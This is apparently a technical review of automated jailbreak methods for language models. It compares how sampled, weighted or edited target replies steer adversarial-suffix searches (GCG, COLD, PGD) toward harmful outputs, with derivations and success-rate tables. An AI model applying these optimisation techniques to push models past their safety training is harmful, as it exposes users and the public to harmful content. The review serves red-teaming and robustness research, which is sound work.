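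Sampling and judging require only the model's replies, so the method can also take its targets from a closed model. Xiu and colleagues do this by sampling from the closed model and computing the gradients on an open one. The target is a response the closed model wrote, but the inner steps make it more likely only under the open model, so the suffix still has to transfer to the closed one.

### Temperature and the trade-off

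AdvPrefix combines harmfulness and reachability in one weighted sum, while the Dynamic Target Attack handles them one after the other. It first samples a batch of replies from the model, which favors reachable targets because a reply the model rarely gives is unlikely to be in the batch. A judge then chooses among the sampled replies by harmfulness alone.

If a certain kind of reply has probability $p$ at the sampling temperature, a batch of $N$ replies contains at least one example with probability

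$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Kinds of reply much rarer than one in $N$ are usually missing from the batch, however harmful they are. Among those that do appear, the search doesn't distinguish common kinds from rare ones. Huang and colleagues posed a similar problem, finding the most harmful reply in a reachable set, and here the batch stands in for that set. However, the batch contains only the model's replies under the current suffix, while the reachable set also includes every reply that another suffix could produce.

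Temperature determines how rare a reply can be and still have a fair chance of appearing. For the limerick model without a suffix:

| Temperature | Refusal | Empty "Sure" | Limerick | Chance of a limerick in 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 93% |

At a temperature of 0.7, most batches contain nothing worth targeting. At 2.0, nearly every batch contains a limerick, but limericks are over 16 times as common as they are at 0.7, so the batch overstates how likely the model is to write one at the lower temperature. A higher temperature gives the judge more harmful replies to choose from, but the search then has to do more to make the model give such a reply under normal conditions. A larger batch has a similar effect because it also lets in rarer replies.

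The January 2026 method has no minimum standard for a target. If every reply in the batch is a refusal, the search picks the highest-scoring refusal and uses the round to make that refusal more likely.

### What the later version changes

Xiu and colleagues revised the method later in 2026 and renamed it Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack. It runs with either a COLD-style or a GCG-style optimiser and has stricter rules for which replies can become targets. A filter first removes replies that are empty, very short or highly repetitive. The remaining replies must reach a fixed harmfulness threshold. If none does, the search draws a larger batch, going from 30 replies to 60 and then 100, before optimising.

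The replies that pass are ranked by a weighted sum of five marks:

$$\Phi(r) = \lambda_h H(r) + \lambda_r R(r) + \lambda_u U(r) + \lambda_a A(r) + \lambda_f C(r)$$

$H$ is harmfulness, $R$ is relevance to the request, $U$ is how specific and useful the reply is, $A$ is how fully it complies instead of refusing, and $C$ is coherence. GPT-4o scores each quality from 1 to 5, and the search rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. The other four qualities address failures that a harmfulness score can miss. For example, if the request was for a limerick about a cat, a limerick about a dog would breach the toy model's training just as much, but it would score lower on relevance.

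Because the score is a sum, high marks for some qualities can make up for a low mark elsewhere. This matters most in the test that ends the search, which uses the same five qualities, with a weight of 0.4 on harmfulness and 0.15 on each of the others, and passes a reply at 0.6. A completely harmless reply with full marks for everything else would just pass. The separate threshold is meant to prevent this when the search chooses a target, but it may be fairly easy to meet. In one published search against Llama 3, Xiu and colleagues label the targets from the first, second and sixth rounds as refusals. Either the threshold was low or the judge gave fairly high harmfulness marks to refusals that dwelt on the harmful topic.

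None of the five marks measures reachability directly. Xiu and colleagues say their scorer rejects replies that would be hard to induce, and they define coherence relative to the current adversarial prompt. But GPT-4o, which judges coherence, is told to assess only whether a reply is understandable, fluent and well organised, and it has no access to the tested model's probabilities. The coherence mark may still help indirectly, since fluent text is usually more likely than gibberish. Otherwise reachability depends on the sampling, as in the January version.

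The other main change is that the suffix starts short, and the search adds tokens only when the best score has not improved for several rounds. A longer suffix can elicit a wider range of replies, so adding tokens can help when the search finds good targets but can't get the model to produce anything like them. Across the 40 models that Xiu and colleagues attacked, the average suffix was 7.34 tokens long. In their comparison, GCG and COLD-Attack used 20-token suffixes.

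### Are sampled targets in high-density regions?

The main argument for sampled targets is that they lie in relatively high-density regions of the model's output, where "density" means probability, while a fixed affirmative opening lies in a region of extremely low density. The January paper illustrates this with the log-probabilities of two targets:

| Target | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
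|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −52.63 | −39.07, after thousands of iterations |
| Sampled | −36.68 | −28.03, after a few steps |

Before any optimisation, the sampled target was, at face value, about eight million times as likely as the fixed one, and more likely than the fixed one was after thousands of iterations.

These numbers are sums over all the tokens in a text, and each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that comparing answers by such sums often just selects the shortest one. Dividing by length can reverse a comparison. If both targets had 20 tokens, their averages per token would be −2.63 for the fixed target and −1.83 for the sampled one. If the sampled target had only ten tokens and the fixed one still had 20, the sampled target's average would be −3.67, which is worse than the fixed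 target's. The sampled target has the better average as long as it is at least 70% as long as the fixed one. Fixed targets are usually short openings, so the sampled target is probably long enough, and correcting for length may well strengthen the case for it.

A per-token average, however, favours longer texts, because later tokens are usually easier to predict than the first few. The result also depends on how the model splits words into tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares the probabilities of paired sentences, found that dividing by length replaced one bias with another. In its tests, "himself" took two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns took one.

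Comparing each target's log-probability with its own starting value avoids the problem of length. The log-probability rose by 13.56 for the fixed target and by 8.65 for the sampled target, but the fixed target needed far more iterations. This is reasonable evidence, though from a single example, that a sampled target is easier to make likely.

It is weaker evidence for high density. Any particular long text is improbable, even one typical of the model. If a model chose among ten equally likely words at each of 20 positions, every reply would have a log-probability of −46, yet all of them would be ordinary. A figure such as −36.68 therefore has to be compared with the model's usual replies. Yang and colleagues found that the loss on the first ten tokens of Llama 3's replies to harmless requests was at most 0.24. A 20-token target with a log-probability of −36.68 has an average loss of 1.83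 per token. With the same log-probability, the sampled target would need more than 150 tokens for its average to fall to 0.24.

A reply sampled at a temperature of 2.0 may also be one that the model would rarely give at 0.7, where the attack has to work. The limerick model understates this difference because it has only two options at each stage, whereas a real model has tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a real model gives one token a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among 10,000 others. At a temperature of 2.0, those 10,000 tokens together have a probability of 91%. Most draws would then produce a token that the model would almost never use at 0.7, and the rest of the reply would have to continue from it.

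Tests of open models suggest that a temperature of 2.0 is well outside the range where they write normally. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that the usual defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0. He ran 13 models on maths problems and a multiple-choice exam. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the exam scores of six of them, including Llama 3 8B, by 17 to 38 percentage points. The scores fell because more replies ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because the models gave more wrong answers. Of the Llama 3.1 replies cut off at 1.3, all those that La Rosa had checked were degenerate text. All three models he tested at temperatures up to 2.0 eventually fell below half the accuracy they had at 0.7.

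That was without any limit on which tokens the model could draw. The later version of the attack samples only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, and only from as many of those as make up 95% of the probability. In the example above, limiting the choice to 50 tokens would restore the favoured token to about 95%. But limits like these don't fully solve the problem on Llama 3. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 75% to 54% when sampling was limited to the 20 most likely tokens, and from 76% to 47% when it was limited to the tokens making up 90% of the probability. The smaller Qwen3 4B scored about 93% at both temperatures with either limit, so the effect of a high sampling temperature depends heavily on the model.

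The published targets are consistent with this. Many of those from Llama 3 are garbled, with repeated words, broken grammar and pieces of a refusal next to pieces of an answer. The later version's filter checks for repetition, so it would miss the many targets that are jumbles of different words. The coherence mark should catch some of them, but one chosen target is still labeled "fragmented harmful".

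A garbled target may still be useful. In a published search against gpt-oss-20b, the target was a clumsy fraudulent message, and the model's final reply was a fluent message of the same type, worded differently. The suffix had evidently made that kind of reply more likely without making the model copy the target. So the method can work even if its targets are not in high-density regions. A target only needs to be easier to approach than the usual opening and to lead towards a harmful answer.

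### How much of the reply to target

Step 3 also affects the balance between harmfulness and reachability. Xiu and colleagues varied the length of the target and measured the attack success rate:

| Target length | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 87% |
| 20 tokens | 94% |
| 140 tokens | 80% |

In the limerick model, a five-token target would end before the word "limerick", so its loss would be the same with suffixes A and B, which is the problem sampled targets were supposed to solve. A twenty-token target would include part of the first line, so its loss would differ between the two. That could explain the gain from 5 to 20 tokens, although the difference is small enough that chance may account for part of it. The high success rate at five tokens is more surprising, because so few tokens can hardly contain anything harmful. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come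 from getting the reply to start in a way that is natural for the model.

Evidence about refusals supports a similar target length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token usually appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal, so by the end of a 20-token target, the model has passed the point where it would normally start refusing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, also concludes that refusal depends on more than the first token but hardly on the second half of the response.

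*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why safety training has most of its effect early in a reply. A model learns little from a training token that it already predicts well. Even a model without safety training can continue a refusal with some confidence once it has begun, so the later words teach it little. Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 without safety training, and for both kinds of reply, the probability the models gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that the training signal weakens at later positions, which leaves more of the original model's preferences in place there.

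This tendency to continue in the same direction also helps the attacker, and a model should be more likely to continue a harmful answer after 140 tokens of it than after 20. Zhang and colleagues' tests of long prefills support this. The success rate with 140-token targets is therefore probably lower because they are harder to reach.

That difficulty probably has two causes. First, a longer text sampled at temperature 2.0 is more likely to include a token that the model would not plausibly use at ordinary temperature. If each token had a 95% chance of being plausible, 36% of 20-token targets would contain only plausible tokens, compared with fewer than 0.1% of 140-token targets. Second, the loss is an average over the target's tokens, so each token has a twentieth of the weight in a 20-token target but a 140th in a 140-token target. With a long target, the search can therefore lower the loss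 by making many later tokens more likely while the first few, which largely decide whether the model refuses, remain unlikely.

The best target length may differ for models with other safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. On safety prompts, the difference between the trained and original models' probabilities persisted throughout the response rather than fading after the first few tokens. A suffix that gets such a model to produce the first 20 target tokens may leave much of the model's resistance in place.

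## Should the search follow one response, weigh several, or edit one?

The Dynamic Target Attack follows the most harmful reply in each batch and ignores the rest, although the other replies are also informative because they show what the model does when the attack fails. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses several replies at once, steering the search towards those that score well and away from those that score badly. Huang and colleagues start from a single reply, usually a refusal, and edit it until a classifier labels it unsafe. Weighing several replies has the best theoretical justification, but in practice it needs a hand-written opening to start. Editing needs no harmful sample, but it relies more heavily on the classifier.

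### The expected judge score

Suppose a judge gives each reply $y$ a score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1. Geisler and colleagues look for the suffix with the highest expected score over all the replies the model might give:

$$V(s) = \sum_y p(y \mid q \oplus s)\, R(y)$$

If the judge gives every harmful reply a 1 and every other reply a 0, $V(s)$ is the total probability of a harmful reply, and $-\log V(s)$ is the ideal loss from the second section. A judge can also give scores in between. If it is well calibrated, so that 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 are harmful, $V(s)$ is still the probability of a harmful reply.

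Like the ideal loss, this sum is too large to compute and seems to offer no gradient. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around both problems. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid q \oplus s) = \sum_y p(y \mid q \oplus s)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid q \oplus s)$$

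The last expression is an average over the model's own replies, so we can estimate it by sampling. The judge's score only multiplies a gradient, so the judge doesn't need to be differentiable. Reinforcement learning usually uses the same formula to adjust a model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the gradient is with respect to the suffix tokens, as in GCG.

This also avoids most of the sampling that made the ideal loss look impractical. Geisler and colleagues collect at most four replies per step under the current suffix, then compute how likely each of GCG's 512 candidate suffixes makes those replies, instead of sampling new ones for each candidate. But those few replies must represent everything the model might say.

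*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) also aims for the highest expected judge score, but without this kind of search. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to write a prompt that fits a given target response.

### Towards some replies and away from others

With only a few samples, the plain formula gives a noisy estimate. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the search would push up the probability of all three, including the two poor ones, because every score is positive. Over many samples these pushes would largely cancel out, since the probabilities of all replies must add up to one, but three samples are too few for that.

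The remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score. Geisler and colleagues use the average score of the other replies, which gives reply $i$ out of $K$ the weight

$$w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)$$

For the three replies above:

| Reply | Score | Average of the other two | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

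The search now moves towards the first reply and away from the other two. Each reply's baseline must exclude that reply's own score so that, if the replies are independent samples from the model, subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the gradient.

The loss is the weighted sum of the replies' negative log-likelihoods. Suppose the search has sampled a limerick, an empty "Sure" and a refusal from the limerick model. If the judge gives the limerick 1 and the other two 0, the limerick's weight is 1 and the other two have weights of −0.5 each.

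| Prompt | Limerick | Empty "Sure" | Refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2.60 |
| Request with suffix A | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 3.82 |
| Request with suffix B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.71 |

Suffix B has the lowest loss, and suffix A does worse than no suffix at all.

With negative weights, a search can lower this loss without limit by making an unwanted reply ever less likely, even if the limerick becomes no more likely. A variant in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* caps each reply's loss at 20 to prevent this. Penalizing the empty "Sure" also penalizes the opening it shares with the limerick, so when two replies start with the same tokens, Geisler and colleagues give those tokens the higher of the two scores.

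### The fixed target as a special case

If we replace the model's samples with a single hand-written opening and always give it a score of 1, the loss reduces to the negative log-likelihood of that opening, which is the ordinary GCG loss. A fixed-target search therefore gives a heavily biased estimate of the expected-score gradient, because it uses only one reply, which the model may never produce and which is treated as harmful without being judged. Following the single best sample is also biased, since that reply gets all the weight however rarely the model produces it, but the reply did come from the model and has been judged.

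Geisler and colleagues call the fixed-target loss inconsistent. An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, a requirement they take from a 2020 paper by Tramer, Carlini and colleagues on testing defences for classifiers. The fixed-target loss fails this requirement on suffixes A and B, which have equal losses but produce a limerick with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50. The expected score $V(s)$ is consistent by construction, provided that the judge scores responses correctly.

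The loss that the search computes is not strictly consistent, as Geisler and colleagues acknowledge. Each reply's weight depends on how its score compares with the others, so the weights don't reflect how good the whole set is. If three replies all score 1, or all score 0, every weight is zero. To give the search a direction in such cases, Geisler and colleagues in effect add an imaginary reply with a score of 0.1 to each baseline. Three harmful replies then get weights of 0.30 each, and three harmless ones get −0.03 each.

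That restores a direction, but it makes losses from different steps misleading to compare. Negative log-likelihoods are positive, so the loss is above zero for the three harmful replies and below zero for the three harmless ones, which makes the failed attack look better. Losses within a step can be compared fairly because every candidate suffix is scored on the same replies and weights. To choose the best suffix of the whole search, Geisler and colleagues use a modified score with a large penalty whenever the model's most likely reply is harmless. They also report that the ordinary loss tracks the attack's progress well in practice.

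### Why it still needs a hand-written opening

If a safety-trained model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and that rate doesn't improve, 500 random replies have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Until one appears, the search can only move away from refusals, and many replies that aren't refusals are also harmless.

Geisler and colleagues therefore choose the replies deliberately. The set contains up to four:

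- a seed, usually the standard affirmative opening, which the tested model extends to 128 tokens;
- the reply the model produces by always picking its most likely next token;
- one random reply, sampled at a temperature of 0.7;
- a harmful reply stored from earlier in the search, once there is one.

The seed is a fixed target under another name. The judge often gives such a short opening a score of zero, so Geisler and colleagues overrule it and set a minimum of 0.5. The weights show how the seed's influence can fade. Assume that the seed stays at 0.5, that refusals score 0 and harmful replies 1, and that the imaginary reply is included:

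| Stage | Seed | Most likely reply | Random reply | Stored reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled replies are refusals | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.20 | none |
| The search has stored a harmful reply | 0.23 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.85 |
| The most likely reply is harmful too | −0.03 | 0.60 | −0.65 | 0.60 |

Geisler and colleagues' search against Llama 3 at first resembled GCG with an added push away from the model's refusals. Once it found a harmful reply, that reply became the main target. By the last stage, the search was moving very slightly away from the opening it began with, which never had to become very likely.

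This selection biases the estimate. The seed may be a reply the model would never give, the stored reply comes from an earlier suffix, and the most likely reply is always included, whatever its probability. Geisler and colleagues suggest that reweighting the samples could remove much of the bias, but they kept the simpler version because it worked.

An unbiased estimate would be very noisy. If a judge gives 1 to a fraction $p$ of replies and 0 to the rest, the average score of $K$ random replies has a relative standard error of

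$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pK}}$$

With $p = 0.02$ and four replies, the error is 3.5 times the quantity being estimated. Reducing the error to a tenth of that quantity would take 4,900 replies at every step. A few well-chosen replies give the search a usable direction with far less computation, although not exactly the direction in which the expected score rises fastest.

### Results of weighing replies

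Geisler and colleagues tested their loss on 200 requests from HarmBench, with 20-token suffixes and 500 steps for GCG. They also tested it with Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), an optimiser that adjusts a continuous version of all the adversarial tokens at once. They scored only the model's most likely reply to each final prompt. The table gives success rates in percent, with the fixed target to the left of each arrow and the weighted replies to the right.

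| Tested model | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 → 88 | 56 → 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 → 87 | 54 → 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 → 56 | 17 → 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 → 73 | 57 → 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 → 95 | 87 → 94 |

Success rose in every case, though only slightly for PGD on Llama 2. Some successful replies began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. A search for an affirmative opening would have penalized a suffix for producing such replies.

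An ablation on Llama 3 added the replies one at a time:

| Replies in the loss | Success |
|---|---|
| Fixed target only | 35% |
| Plus one random reply | 36% |
| Plus an extension of the fixed target to 128 tokens | 34% |
| Plus a stored harmful reply | 56% |
| Plus the most likely reply | 73% |

The random reply brought no gain by itself, which makes sense if it was nearly always a refusal. Storing a harmful reply made a large difference. This supports the idea behind sampled targets, because the tested model actually produced that reply. The further rise to 73% suggests that it also helps to give the search information about the model's current behavior. Geisler and colleagues used only 50 requests for their ablations, while the first and last rows match the results for all 200. The differences between rows are therefore rough, but those in the last two steps are probably too large to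 be due to chance alone.

The gradient seems to matter less than its derivation suggests. Geisler and colleagues separately changed how GCG shortlists candidates and how it makes the final choice. When the new loss made the final choice, random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, and the old fixed-target gradient was also good enough for the shortlist. Judging candidates by several replies evidently accounted for much of the improvement. They suspect that the gradient mattered so little because GCG tries so many candidates at each step.

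A well-chosen fixed opening gives most of the improvement over the usual opening without weighing any replies. On Llama 3, GCG reached 70% success with an AdvPrefix opening, compared with 73% for the weighted replies and their standard seed. Using the AdvPrefix opening as the seed raised success to 81%, so the two methods are partly complementary.

Weighing several responses is also slower. On an H100 graphics processor, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds. A step with the new loss took 2.6 seconds when the replies were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful, mostly because the likelihood of longer replies had to be computed under all 512 candidates. At those rates, 500 steps take 11 minutes with GCG and between 22 and 110 minutes with the new loss. The extra time still appears worthwhile. When Geisler and colleagues let GCG take 5,000 steps and compared success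 by running time, the new loss succeeded more often on Llama 3 over most of the range of times.

### Editing the model's current reply

The NonTextual Target Attack, from Huang and colleagues, does not wait for a harmful reply to appear. It takes whatever the model says now and works out how that reply would have to change for a classifier to call it unsafe. One round goes as follows:

1. The tested model replies to the request with the current suffix.
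2. The search represents the reply as a grid of scores over the classifier's vocabulary, much as COLD-Attack does with the suffix, so gradients can pass through the classifier.
3. It adjusts the grid to make the reply more unsafe without moving far from the original meaning. From time to time it turns the grid back into words, and it stops editing when the classifier labels those words unsafe.
4. It translates the change into the tested model's vocabulary, since the two models may split words differently, and adds it to the original reply.
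5. It adjusts the suffix to bring the model's predictions closer to the edited reply. The new suffix produces a new reply, and the process repeats until the classifier labels the model's own reply unsafe.

In the third step, the search minimises

$$-\log S(z) + \lambda \big(1 - \cos(e(z), e(z_0))\big)$$

where $z_0$ is the original reply, $z$ is the edited one, $S$ is the classifier's probability of "unsafe" and $e$ turns a reply into a vector that represents its meaning. The second term is the penalty that stands in for reachability, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

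"NonTextual" means that nobody prescribes the words of the answer, though each round still has a target, the edited reply. Huang and colleagues describe the method as the first gradient-based attack to optimise a prompt without a target text. That claim depends on a narrow definition, since Geisler and colleagues had already used gradients to maximise the probability of harm. Geisler and colleagues cite Wichers, Denison and Beirami, who in 2024 made the generated text continuous so that gradients could pass through both the tested model and a judge.

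The penalty on meaning may not reliably measure reachability. "I can't write a limerick about your cat" and "I can write a limerick about your cat" share nearly all their words, and a vector of meaning may place them close together. A safety-trained model can still assign the first a high probability and the second a very low one. AdvPrefix uses likelihood under the tested model, which would measure that difference directly.

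The edit can also exploit the classifier's mistakes, much as small changes to a picture can mislead an image classifier. A weak limerick classifier might flag "I can write a limerick about your cat", which contains no limerick. Turning the grid back into words and checking the text again removes edits that work only as numbers, but not sentences that fool the classifier as ordinary text.

### What the optimality proof covers

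Huang and colleagues prove that the search can be split into two parts and still find the best prompt. The first part finds the most unsafe reply that any permitted prompt can produce, and the second finds a prompt that produces it. No other permitted prompt can lead to a more unsafe reply, because the first part would have found that reply instead.

To guarantee that a most unsafe reply exists, the proof treats prompts and replies as continuous and assumes that the model and the classifier respond smoothly to changes in them. These assumptions are hardly needed for real text. There are finitely many suffixes of limited length, so if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, one of the resulting replies must score highest.

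The more important assumption is that both searches succeed exactly. The method penalises edits that change the reply's meaning, but it doesn't check that a suffix can produce the edited reply. If none can, the second search finds a nearby reply instead, and the proof doesn't show how unsafe that reply will be. Suppose the edited reply scores 0.95 but is unreachable. The nearest reachable reply might be a polite refusal that scores 0.05, while another reachable reply with quite different wording would have scored 0.80.

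Gradient steps may also fail to reach the best solution in either search, and turning the continuous suffix into words can undo some of the progress, as in COLD-Attack. The proof therefore justifies the two-part plan, but experiments are needed to show whether the method for carrying it out works.

### How far the results depend on the judge

In those experiments, Huang and colleagues gave each attack 100 iterations on 100 requests from AdvBench. Against Llama 3, their method succeeded on 95% according to the GPTFuzzer classifier, which had also guided the search, and on 97% according to the HarmBench judge. They then asked three general-purpose models to judge the replies. The table shows their method beside the strongest of seven other attacks under each judge:

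| Judge | NonTextual Target Attack | Strongest other attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 95% | 64% |
| HarmBench | 97% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 52% |

The method came first under every judge, but its lead fell from 31 points to between 4 and 12. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't overfit to one classifier. Their stronger evidence is that the search worked about equally well when guided by three other classifiers, with success rates on Llama 3 between 95% and 98%. However, they again scored those results with GPTFuzzer and the HarmBench judge, not with the stricter judges, so the high rates may partly reflect weaknesses that safety classifiers share.

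Weighing several replies can also overfit to a judge. In the GCG experiments, Geisler and colleagues used the HarmBench judge both to guide the search and to score the results. With PGD, they guided the search with a smaller judge, so the overfitting shows up as a gap between the two judges' scores. On Gemma 1.1 7B, the attack success rate was 93% under the smaller judge, but 77% under the HarmBench judge on the same 128 tokens and 84% on 512 tokens. On Llama 3, the ranking of the two losses depended on the length of the reply. Under the HarmBench judge, the new loss did worse than the fixed target at 128 tokens (48% against 55%) but better at 512 (69% against 57%).

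The three methods differ in how much they can exploit the judge's mistakes. Picking the best of 30 sampled replies can exploit only the mistakes the judge makes on those 30. Weighing several replies repeats this at every step and steers the suffix towards whatever scored well. Editing a reply follows the classifier's gradient, which can lead to mistakes that sampling would almost never find. Editing also requires the classifier's weights, whereas the other two methods can use any judge that returns a score, including a closed model.

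Editing has lower variance and takes less compute. It doesn't depend on a rare event to start, so chance matters less in the early rounds. It also generates few replies, because much of the computation runs in a classifier that can be far smaller than the tested model. Huang and colleagues report 4.8 hours for 100 requests against Llama 3, or about three minutes each. They used a different graphics processor and fewer iterations than Geisler and colleagues, so the running times are only roughly comparable.

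### The one direct comparison

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* contains the only head-to-head between following one sampled reply and weighing several. Each method had 300 iterations per request on AdvBench:

| Method | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27% | 54% | 64% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98.8% |

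The gap is large, but Xiu and colleagues developed the winning method and ran the comparison themselves. They used GPT-4o with the same five marks to choose their method's targets and to score every method's success, which favours their method because it optimises those marks. Equal numbers of iterations also don't mean equal computation. An iteration of REINFORCE with GCG tests hundreds of candidate suffixes, while an iteration of the winning method's default version adjusts a continuous suffix once, with at least 30 sampled replies for every ten adjustments.

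It is also unclear how closely the REINFORCE baseline matches the original method. Xiu and colleagues list the settings of their other four baselines, but for REINFORCE they refer to a description of a variant they built into their own attack. Geisler and colleagues had reported 73% for REINFORCE on Llama 3, while Xiu and colleagues reported 27%. The two evaluations used different requests, judges and numbers of steps, so the gap does not prove that the baseline was faulty, but it is large enough to call for an independent test.

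Even a fair comparison of these two attacks wouldn't settle whether to follow one reply or several, because they differ in many other ways. The winning method also filters its targets, lengthens its suffix when progress stalls and, by default, uses a different optimiser. Xiu and colleagues describe a variant that would test the question better, because it keeps the rest of their attack but replaces the single best target with a weighted combination of the four best harmful replies. They report no separate results for it. They also leave the NonTextual Target Attack out of their comparison, and Huang and colleagues tested neither of the other two methods, although the papers share four authors.

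## What changes when targets are sampled again each round?

All three methods sample new replies from the model after changing the suffix, which creates a feedback loop. The suffix affects the model's replies, the next target comes from those replies, and that target determines the next change to the suffix. If one round makes harmful replies even slightly more common, the next round has better targets to choose from. The loop can also reinforce a bad target or a judge's mistake.

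### Why a small shift can be enough

A search that follows the best reply in each batch first needs a batch with something harmful in it. If each reply is harmful with probability $p$, a batch of $N$ contains at least one harmful reply with probability $1 - (1 - p)^N$, the formula that the third section used to compare temperatures. Here the temperature stays the same and the suffix changes $p$. For batches of 30:

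| $p$ | Chance of a harmful reply in the batch | Average number of batches until the first one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 334 |
| 0.001 | 3% | 34 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 0.02 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 96% | 1.04 |

Feedback helps the search most when the model already gives harmful replies occasionally. If $p$ rises from 0.02 to 0.10, nearly every batch contains a harmful reply, instead of fewer than half. Someone using the model might not notice this change, since nine replies in ten would still be harmless. The same fivefold increase from 0.0001 raises a batch's chance of containing a harmful reply only from 0.3% to 1.5%.

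Suppose that a round with a harmful target multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by five, and that a round without one changes nothing. If the probability $p$ of a harmful reply starts at 0.02, the search takes 2.2 rounds on average to find its first harmful target. That target raises $p$ to 0.09, so the next batch has a 95% chance of containing another, which would raise $p$ to 0.34. The search therefore spends most of its time finding the first harmful reply.

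The number of rounds needed should vary a lot between requests, and in the later version of the attack it does. Against the open model MiMo-7B-RL, Xiu and colleagues needed a median of 2 rounds and a mean of 16.9, and one request took 926. If every request had the same constant chance of success per round, a mean of 16.9 would imply a median of about 12 rather than 2, so some requests must have been far harder than others.

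They also ran the later version at four sampling temperatures, with a limit of 30 rounds. At a temperature of 2.0, the attack had succeeded on over 80% of requests after two rounds and on nearly all of them after six. At the lower temperatures, it started more slowly but reached between 95% and 98%. The difference in speed fits the formula, because a higher temperature makes harmful replies more common in each batch. But these results aren't evidence of feedback, because repeated sampling can raise the success rate on its own. At a temperature of 0.7, a batch of 30 from the limerick model contains a limerick only 14% of the time, but 30 batches would contain at least one 99% of the time even if the suffix never changed.

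### The link to expectation-maximisation

Sampling replies, favouring those with high scores and then making them more likely resembles expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method that improves an objective by repeatedly building and raising a lower bound on it. This resemblance is a theoretical reason to expect feedback to help. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2025) uses EM to train a model's weights. The algebra also works for a suffix, because it doesn't depend on what is being adjusted.

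Write $p_s(y)$ for the probability of reply $y$ when the prompt ends with suffix $s$. The goal is to raise the expected judge score $V(s) = \sum_y p_s(y) R(y)$. Let $\rho$ be any set of weights that add up to one, spread over replies with a positive score. Multiplying and dividing by $\rho(y)$ gives

$$\log V(s) = \log \sum_y \rho(y)\, \frac{p_s(y) R(y)}{\rho(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y \rho(y) \log \frac{p_s(y) R(y)}{\rho(y)} = B(s, \rho)$$

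The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so $B$ is a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected score for any choice of weights. EM alternates between two steps.

The E-step keeps the current suffix $s_t$ and chooses the weights that make the bound as high as possible:

$$\rho_t(y) = \frac{p_{s_t}(y) R(y)}{V(s_t)}$$

These weights are the model's probabilities for the replies, multiplied by the judge's scores and rescaled to add up to one. They make the fraction inside the logarithm the same for every reply, so the bound equals $\log V(s_t)$.

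The M-step keeps the weights and changes the suffix. Only one part of the bound depends on the suffix, the weighted log-likelihood $\sum_y \rho_t(y) \log p_s(y)$, so the M-step raises that. Together the two steps give

$$\log V(s_{t+1}) \ge B(s_{t+1}, \rho_t) \ge B(s_t, \rho_t) = \log V(s_t)$$

The expected score can therefore never fall from one round to the next.

In reinforcement learning, this procedure is called reward-weighted regression. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Peters and Schaal (2007). Language-model developers use versions of it to train models on their own best answers. In *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote many solutions to maths and programming problems, a checker kept the correct ones, and the researchers fine-tuned the model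 on those and repeated the process. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) still builds on this work. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2023 method by Sordoni and others that uses EM to improve a frozen model's prompts instead of changing its weights.

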